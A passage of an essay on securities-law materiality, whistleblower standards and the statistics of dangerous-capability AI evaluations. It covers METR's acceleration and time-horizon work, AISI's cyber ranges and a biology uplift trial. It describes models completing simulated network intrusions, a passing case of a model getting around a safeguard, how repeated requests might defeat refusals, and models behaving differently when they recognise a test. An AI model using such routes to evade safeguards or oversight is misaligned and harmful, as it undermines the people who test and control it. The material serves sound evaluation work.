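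Marshall's test works well enough for facts that already exist, but it's unclear how to apply it to an event that may never happen. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been talking to a buyer. In December 1978 its board approved an offer of $46 a share, and investors who had already sold for less sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure.

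Justice Blackmun rejected this as a bright-line rule that would leave out information investors care about. He wrote that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both "the indicated probability that the event will occur" and the expected size of its effect on the company. Even early talks can therefore be material when the company might cease to exist.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion will probably lose a small lawsuit, and there is a slight chance that a regulator will ban its main product.

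| | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 90% | $2 million | $1.8 million | 0.18% |
| Ban | 5% | $600 million | $30 million | 3% |

The ban is far less likely but matters much more to an investor. Blackmun did not tell judges to do this multiplication, and he set no cut-off. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that anything below 5% of a figure such as profit is too small to matter. In 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, warned companies not to rely on that rule alone.

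This is close to Judge Wright's reasoning about leaded petrol, and a researcher's lawyer could use it in the same way to interpret "material" in SB 53. The argument is decent but not conclusive, because in securities law "material" describes information that bears on someone's decision to buy, sell or vote. SB 53 applies the word to the risk itself and doesn't name anyone whose decision counts.

The two laws also measure magnitude differently. Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. If the same $1 billion company had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cost the public $100 billion, the expected public loss would be $1 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders would be at most $10 million. A court that borrows Blackmun's balancing for SB 53 should count the deaths and damage, not the fall in the share price, which the Act excludes.

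### The cold remedy

Companies that wanted a firmer rule than Blackmun's proposed a statistical one. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc nasal spray and gel that accounted for about 70% of its sales, according to the National Law Review. Investors accused the company of hiding reports that Zicam had destroyed some users' sense of smell, a condition called anosmia.

The reports came from specialists. In 1999 Alan Hirsch, who ran a clinic for smell and taste disorders, phoned Matrixx about a cluster of his patients. He mentioned earlier research suggesting that zinc in the nose could be harmful. He also described a patient who had lost the sense of smell after using Zicam without having a cold, which mattered because colds can also damage smell. In 2002 a Matrixx executive phoned Miriam Linschoten, a University of Colorado researcher who was treating another user. He told her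 that other customers had complained and the company had done no studies of its own. She sent him summaries of the older research.

By September 2003 her colleague Bruce Jafek was ready to present the cases of a man who had felt severe burning in his nose and immediately lost his sense of smell, and of ten other users with similar symptoms. Matrixx told Jafek he did not have permission to use the product's name, and he removed it.

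A month later, Matrixx told investors that it was "poised for growth" and had "very strong momentum" (Liptak 2011, *Supreme Court Rules Against Zicam Maker*). In November it warned them that product-liability claims *could* hurt the business, but did not mention that two users had already sued over lost smell. When the press reported in early 2004 that the FDA was looking into complaints, Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading" and said clinical trials had established Zicam's safety. The share price recovered, then fell sharply after a television programme covered Jafek's findings. Less than two weeks later, the company said there was not enough scientific evidence to determine whether Zicam affected smell.

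The trial judge dismissed the investors' suit because they had not alleged a statistically significant number of cases. The Ninth Circuit reversed in October 2009, and Matrixx appealed. According to Gibson Dunn (2011), three other appeals courts had sided with drug companies on this question.

Matrixx asked the Supreme Court to hold that reports of harm are material only if there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk. Its concern was sensible, because some users of any popular medicine will fall ill for other reasons. A significance test is also a clear rule that a company can apply before deciding what to publish.

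Justice Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Court in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), held that requiring statistical significance for materiality would "artificially exclude" information that reasonable investors would want, as quoted in *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument* (2011) on Jim Hamilton's blog. She reasoned that doctors and regulators often infer that a drug causes harm without statistically significant data, because a side effect may be too rare to show up in a trial, and researchers can't ethically give people a drug in order to injure them. They look at how soon the harm followed the dose, whether there is a plausible biological mechanism, and what else could explain the harm. If the FDA will act on such evidence, a reasonable investor may care about it too.

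She also considered the stakes for users. A cold goes away by itself and shops sell many other remedies, so even a small risk of permanently losing their sense of smell could persuade customers to stop buying Zicam. That would be very serious for the company, which made most of its money from the product.

Under Sotomayor's opinion, reports of harm are not material merely because they exist, since their existence does not show that the drug caused the harm. "Something more" is needed. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that the Court thought this could come from the source, content and context of the reports, considered alongside the company's own public statements. In this case, three medical professionals had independently noticed the problem in more than ten patients who had used Zicam, and older research offered an explanation. The same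 number of vague, anonymous complaints would have been very weak evidence.

The ruling is also limited because the Court assumed the investors' allegations were true in order to decide whether their suit could continue. It did not find that Zicam destroys the sense of smell or that Matrixx had committed fraud. In 2009 the FDA warned people to stop using the nasal products, but the investors' case didn't depend on that later warning.

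An employee of an AI company can cite *Matrixx* to answer the objection that a test was too small to be statistically significant. But the employee also needs the "something more" that the Court required, such as a log showing how a model got around a safeguard.

### Opinions, half-truths and silence

Matrixx made its position worse by confidently denying something without the evidence to support the denial. Companies usually avoid this by presenting uncertain claims as opinions. An AI developer might write, "We believe this model does not meet our threshold for dangerous biological capability." If the model turns out to be dangerous, has the developer said anything false?

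Justice Kagan answered a similar question in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, filed a registration statement before selling shares. A company uses this document to tell buyers about its business and risks, and Omnicare wrote in it that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for misleading statements in a registration statement even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

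Kagan held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company omits important facts about what it knew or how it looked into the matter, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would understand from the opinion. If a company says "We believe our conduct is lawful" but has never asked a lawyer, or has ignored its lawyers' warnings, investors will assume it has better grounds than it does, because they expect the opinion to fit "the information in the issuer's possession at the time".

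Kagan did not require companies to publish every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's view, even if that lawyer is later proved right. Readers know that an opinion often involves weighing conflicting facts, and they take account of any hedges in the statement.

Applied to a system card, this would treat a developer that ran serious tests and reached a debatable conclusion differently from one that never ran the tests, or ran them and hid the main result. *Omnicare* is about statements to investors, and most system cards are not addressed to them. But SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court applying that ban to a developer's opinion would have to answer Kagan's question.

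Saying nothing is safer for a company, at least under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel, including a dirty heavy oil used by ships. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency approved a strict worldwide limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. An investment fund, Moab Partners, argued that SEC regulations required Macquarie to disclose known trends and that its silence was therefore fraud.

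In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, doesn't violate the relevant part of Rule 10b-5. That part forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Sotomayor's example of a half-truth was a child who tells his parents he had dessert when he ate the whole cake. A child who doesn't mention the cake at all has made a pure omission.

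The ruling gives companies a reason to say less about risks they are unsure of, although the SEC can still punish them for leaving out required information. The ruling matters much less for a company selling shares for the first time, because Section 11 can make it liable for omitting facts "required to be stated" in its registration statement.

### What an employee has to believe

Investors who sue for fraud must prove, among other things, that the missing fact was material and, under Rule 10b-5, that the company acted with intent or recklessness. Employees who report fraud don't have to prove either to be protected from retaliation. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report conduct they "reasonably believe" to be one of several kinds of fraud or a violation of SEC rules. The pending federal AI bill uses the same phrase.

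The leading interpretation comes from a case about clinical-trial data. Parexel tested medicines for drug companies, and two of its employees, Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer, reported that colleagues had falsified trial records. They said Parexel retaliated against them. A Labor Department judge dismissed their complaint because they had not reported a fraud on shareholders. At the time, the department required a report to relate "definitively and specifically" to a violation listed in the statute.

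The department's Administrative Review Board abandoned that requirement in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). Under its decision, employees must sincerely believe that they are reporting a listed violation, and the belief must be reasonable for somebody with the same training and experience in the same circumstances. They can be mistaken, and they don't need to name the law or prove the elements of fraud, such as materiality or intent. They can also report a violation that hasn't happened yet if they reasonably believe it is likely.

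This is much like the disinterested-observer test for federal employees, and it helps employees when the underlying evidence is uncertain. Suppose a company hides an alarming test result, and experienced securities lawyers think there is a 40% chance that a court would find the result material. Investors who sued would probably lose on that point. An employee who reported the concealment could still win, because a sensible person could have thought the result material.

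Several federal appeals courts have since dropped the "definitively and specifically" rule. In *Rhinehimer v. U.S. Bancorp Investments* (2015), the Sixth Circuit upheld a $250,000 verdict for a financial adviser who had reported a colleague's unsuitable trades for an elderly client. The employer argued that the adviser lacked facts to support each element of fraud, but the court ruled that he didn't need them.

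Some employees still lose under the more forgiving test. In *Beacom v. Oracle* (2016), a sales executive complained that the company was giving investors false revenue forecasts. The Eighth Circuit adopted the standard from *Sylvester* but held that his belief was unreasonable for someone with his sales experience. The forecasts had been wrong by less than $10 million, a trivial amount for a company that earned billions each year.

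*Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014) gives safety researchers the most reason to worry. Christian Nielsen, a fire-safety engineer, complained that his company was approving designs without proper review. This could plainly endanger people, but he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he had to connect the lapse to fraud. The Second Circuit held that an employee's belief can't be "wholly untethered" from the violations the statute lists. Nielsen had not explained how the poor reviews would deceive shareholders or cost them anything significant.

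An AI researcher relying on Sarbanes-Oxley would also have to connect the danger to fraud. If a company tells investors candidly that its model is dangerous and then releases it, there may be no fraud to report. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report that a company has hidden a danger, so evidence of the danger alone is not enough. SB 53's danger provision doesn't require evidence of concealment, which is its main advantage over Sarbanes-Oxley for a researcher with a frightening test result.

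Even if the belief was reasonable, the employer may deny that it meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify under SEC rules that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor then recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him nearly $1 million, but the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

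In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. A manager who dismisses someone for reporting fraud has broken the law even if the manager feels no hostility and thinks the person would be happier elsewhere. In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely. SB 53 and the federal AI bill also use the contributing-factor standard, so an AI company could hardly defend a dismissal by showing that it bore the researcher no ill will.

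### What Anthropic told its investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in preparation for selling shares to the public. It amended the document several times in the following weeks. In one paragraph, the company had to describe an uncertain safety judgment to investors. The judgment concerned a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

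According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, and the company says its latest model isn't close. The other is to *observe or expect* a doubling in the rate of progress, so that its models improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

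The company's statements changed quickly, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reports in the middle of the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Original S-1 | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
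| November 2 | First amendment | It had already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's two reports | Progress was about twice as fast, and models in July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

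Like Matrixx's warning about lawsuits, Anthropic's original S-1 described something that had already happened as a possibility. Anthropic corrected it within a week, before completing the sale, as the amendment process is meant to allow. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, and Anthropic was still revising its statement on November 17, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

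The second amendment is more unusual because Anthropic told investors that it was relying on a forecast. It wrote that its determination depended on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. It also said that much of its data came from "lagging indicators", which reveal an acceleration only after it has begun. It did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

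METR's reports supplied some of the missing numbers. Its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's researchers and studying internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

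Part of that estimate came from a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The threshold is a doubling, so the benchmarks alone couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

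An investor who read both documents therefore knew what kind of evidence Anthropic had used and roughly how uncertain a well-informed outsider was about the current pace, but couldn't check the forecast itself. Under *Omnicare*, that probably doesn't make the November 10 statement misleading. Anthropic described the basis of its opinion and didn't claim to have observed more than it had, and nothing public suggests that its unpublished forecasts contradict its conclusion. If Anthropic had withheld a forecast of slower progress, the statement would probably be misleading. Companies selling shares for the first time also can't use the statutory protection for many other forecasts.

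The August risk report is harder to defend. Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling its pace, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

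METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models in use on July 15 might already have crossed the threshold, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it, so the public statement was accurate as a best guess. But the doubt was part of the company's own assessment, unlike in Kagan's example, where it came from one junior employee. A reader told "less than 2" would not have guessed that the estimate was almost exactly 2. If Anthropic had put the sentence in a registration statement, investors would have had a respectable argument that it hid how close the call was.

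An employee who had read both versions in August could reasonably have believed that the public one was misleading. The same documents would have been much weaker evidence of catastrophic danger, since METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. The employee could not have relied on Sarbanes-Oxley, since section 806 doesn't cover a company merely because it is preparing to sell shares. SB 53 might have protected a report that Anthropic had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but Anthropic could have answered that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

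Investors may not have considered the November announcement bad news. A company that improves its products twice as fast could earn much more, even though its safety staff have less time to find problems. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticised the original filing for saying little about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic's decision does help employees in one respect. The company treated a forecast as enough evidence that it had met a safety threshold, because waiting for measurements could mean acting too late. A developer that makes safety decisions this way would find it awkward to argue that an employee can't reasonably rely on the same forecasts. It could still argue that the forecasts show only faster research, and the employee would need other evidence linking faster research to catastrophe.

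## How do dangerous-capability evaluations report uncertainty?

METR published a range around its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so readers could see that the benchmarks were consistent with a doubling or with something less. A researcher with an alarming test result needs a range too, because courts ask what a disinterested observer could conclude from the facts, and a score of 70% on 20 questions supports a much weaker conclusion than 70% on 2,000. Testers can use a formula to calculate the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. They usually have to describe other sources of uncertainty in words, such as a possible mistake in the setup or the chance that a more skilled user would have got better performance from the model.

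### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest dangerous-capability evaluations to run. The developer gives the model a few hundred exam questions, for example about why a virology experiment failed, and marks the answers. The result is a percentage, and anyone can calculate its sampling error from the score and the number of questions.

In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model, then judge how much a malicious person would gain from it. They can find problems that no test writer thought of. But a sampling error calculated from, say, six experts' opinions would not be useful, because the developer picked the experts and they may all have missed the same way of getting dangerous help. The most a developer can do is publish how many experts took part, how long they spent and how much they disagreed.

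Uplift trials with novices randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, so testers can report an uncertainty interval for the difference in performance between the two groups. These trials are usually small because they are slow and expensive.

Testers measure cyberattack capability on simulated computer networks called ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain that the model must work through from initial access to the end. Testers count how many runs succeed and how many steps the model completes. Even twenty runs on one range show only how the model does on that network.

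All four kinds depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and an interval calculated from the same results will not show this.

### Sampling error and correlated questions

Suppose the researcher's model answers 140 of 200 virology questions correctly. It scored 70%, but 200 different questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

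SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured score, here from 64% to 76%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score on questions of this kind.

The formula assumes that every question adds independent information, and often it doesn't. Perhaps the 200 questions come in 20 groups of ten, each about a single experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment will get several of the ten wrong together. With m questions in a group and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the variance grows by a factor of

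1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 questions then give about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to 58% to 82%. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended correcting for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and found that on some popular tests the corrected standard error was more than three times the uncorrected one.

Testers can also ask each question several times to average out the randomness in a model's answers, but 2,000 answers to 200 questions are still evidence about only 200 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider class of questions that the set represents. The second accuracy is more uncertain, and it is the one that matters for a report of danger, because attackers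 will not ask exactly the questions on the test.

Results can also mislead when testers count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Which figure is relevant depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and the consequences of a failed attempt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of OpenAI's model, reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. On a harder set built from real software and hardware, its success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard than on Medium, so some of the labels probably don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI.

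### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose the company answers the researcher's letter by running its own test. Its staff try 30 times to get the model to complete a dangerous task with its safeguards on, and they fail every time. These 30 failures don't show that the true success rate is 0%.

If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

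p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So a model that succeeds on nearly one attempt in ten would still look perfectly safe to one in 20 teams that tried this. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, or 10% for 30 attempts. (A two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends, would put the upper limit at 11.6%.)

The bound falls slowly as testers do more work, and a patient attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again:

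| Attempts, all failures | Upper 95% bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

These are upper bounds, not estimates. Thirty failures are just as compatible with a model that can't do the task at all.

The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence if the attempts were similar. Thirty attempts by one employee using one prompt might provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The bound applies only to attackers no more skilled than the testers, and to models that behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test.

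Results for safeguards need the same care. In OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% could mean that a few kinds of request always work, in which case repeating a refused request would be useless, but an attacker who found the right wording could use it every time. It could also mean that any request works about one time in twelve, in which case someone who repeated a request eight times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. OpenAI also restricts and monitors accounts that it considers higher risk, so getting one answer from the model doesn't mean an attacker could carry out an attack unnoticed.

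### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that makes cells glow green.

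The study randomly assigned 77 of its 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received training in techniques or guidance on which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

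Four people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Although "no significant difference" accurately describes the main result, a company couldn't honestly report it as "no uplift".

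Other results look a little more worrying. Of the people with AI, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. But they chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so its result deserves less weight than one from a measure registered in advance.

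The hypothetical researcher's finding that a model can coach beginners *most* of the way through growing a virus resembles these step-by-step results. It could be sound even if hardly any of the volunteers finished.

Hong and colleagues list limitations that no statistical interval covers. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was easier than the real thing, so success wouldn't prove that someone could make a virus at home. On the other hand, the volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. The researchers warn against treating their estimate as the worst case for frontier models, and this warning is more important now that the models they tested are several generations old.

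### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure applies to software work, which matters mainly for judging whether AI can speed up AI research. As foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. That length is the model's time horizon. A simple version of the curve is

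P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks, 80% of the 3-hour ones and 20% of the 48-hour ones.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them roughly tenfold in a year. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

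METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) says the new tasks were needed because models had outgrown the old ones, most of which took people 8 hours or less. The old tasks left the estimates imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person rather than timing someone, and that the model was close to solving every task. When a model solves nearly every task, the test can show that the model is good but can't measure how good it is.

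METR's critics have mostly argued about its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats each estimate as exact, although it may come from a few people who happened to finish the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried this uncertainty through the calculation, which widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, presumably because a mistake in timing people affects old and new models alike. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time more, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the available data.

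The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

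METR also measures the time horizon mainly on tasks with checkable answers. It added some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. An employee who cites the trend in a report therefore has better evidence than one who claims that a particular model can do 27 hours of any kind of work.

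### A hardened network with no defenders

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%, so 30% is only a rough estimate. But even one success was enough to show that a model could complete the simulated attack.

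AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. The models had network access but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

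GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026), so it makes sense to leave that run out. The calculation for zero successes also works in reverse, so 12 successes out of 12 give a lower 95% bound of 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate.

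That bound applies only to the network as AISI set it up, with a misconfigured router that let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the range. They could therefore reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Every run contained this mistake, so 100 more runs would have narrowed the interval without showing how the models would do against a correctly configured router. The mistake may have made the network easier to attack, but it evidently didn't make it easy, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range.

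Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further caveats from the technical report. The range ran automated protection software, but it had no security team watching for intruders and no person or AI to respond to alarms. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, a long time to go unchallenged in a company with such a team. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. One of these guards stored credentials, which may have mattered when the goal was a password. The range also lacked the cloud services that most real companies use, and AISI had disabled safeguards that are present in the public versions of both models.

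Some caveats suggest that the results may understate what the model can do. AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a larger budget would be easy to fund.

Testers have no formula for how much to widen an uncertainty interval when a test has no security team. They can either list the problem, as AISI did, or fix it and run the test again. An employee could reasonably report this result without doing either, but would need to mention the router and the lack of a security team, because a disinterested observer would know both facts.

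### "We found it" and "we cannot rule it out"

One clear success can show that a model has a capability. To show that the model lacks it, a developer needs many failures and good reason to think that nobody else would have gotten better results from the model. When the test results meet neither standard, the developer can say only that it cannot rule the capability out.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having determined that the model had this ability. In one test, small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored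 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic considered this increase, about 2.5-fold, too close to its level of concern to dismiss.

Some of the volunteers in the Boston laboratory could use Opus 4 that same summer, and their group did no better on the main measure. The two results are compatible because a person can write an excellent plan and still kill the cells when carrying it out. Citing only one result would be misleading, whether an employee cited the planning test or a company cited the laboratory trial.

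The FDA rejected similar words as a trigger for drug safety reports, but Anthropic's use of them is easier to defend because it had positive evidence of uplift and its policy required it to show that the model was below the threshold. A developer that had run no tests could not rule the capability out either, but that would be evidence of poor testing, not of danger. An employee who quotes such a statement should therefore also quote the results behind it.

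OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The next level is "Critical", which for cyberattacks means either finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". While Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". By Astra's release in September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold. Constantin reports that AISI thought its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating for both models.

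The assessment changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" within months. The evidence grew stronger during that time, but OpenAI was already preparing safeguards for a Critical model. Someone inside the company who called the danger substantial before September would have had weaker evidence than someone who did so afterwards, but would have turned out to be right about the capability.

Google DeepMind allows for uncertainty by setting alert thresholds somewhat below its "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection. This gives the company a safety margin. In 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. This meant that a later version might reach that level within months. An employee who learns of an alert therefore has evidence that a capability may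 be coming, but not yet that the model has it.

Anthropic now sets a lower threshold of biological danger for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

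### How much the developers commit to numbers

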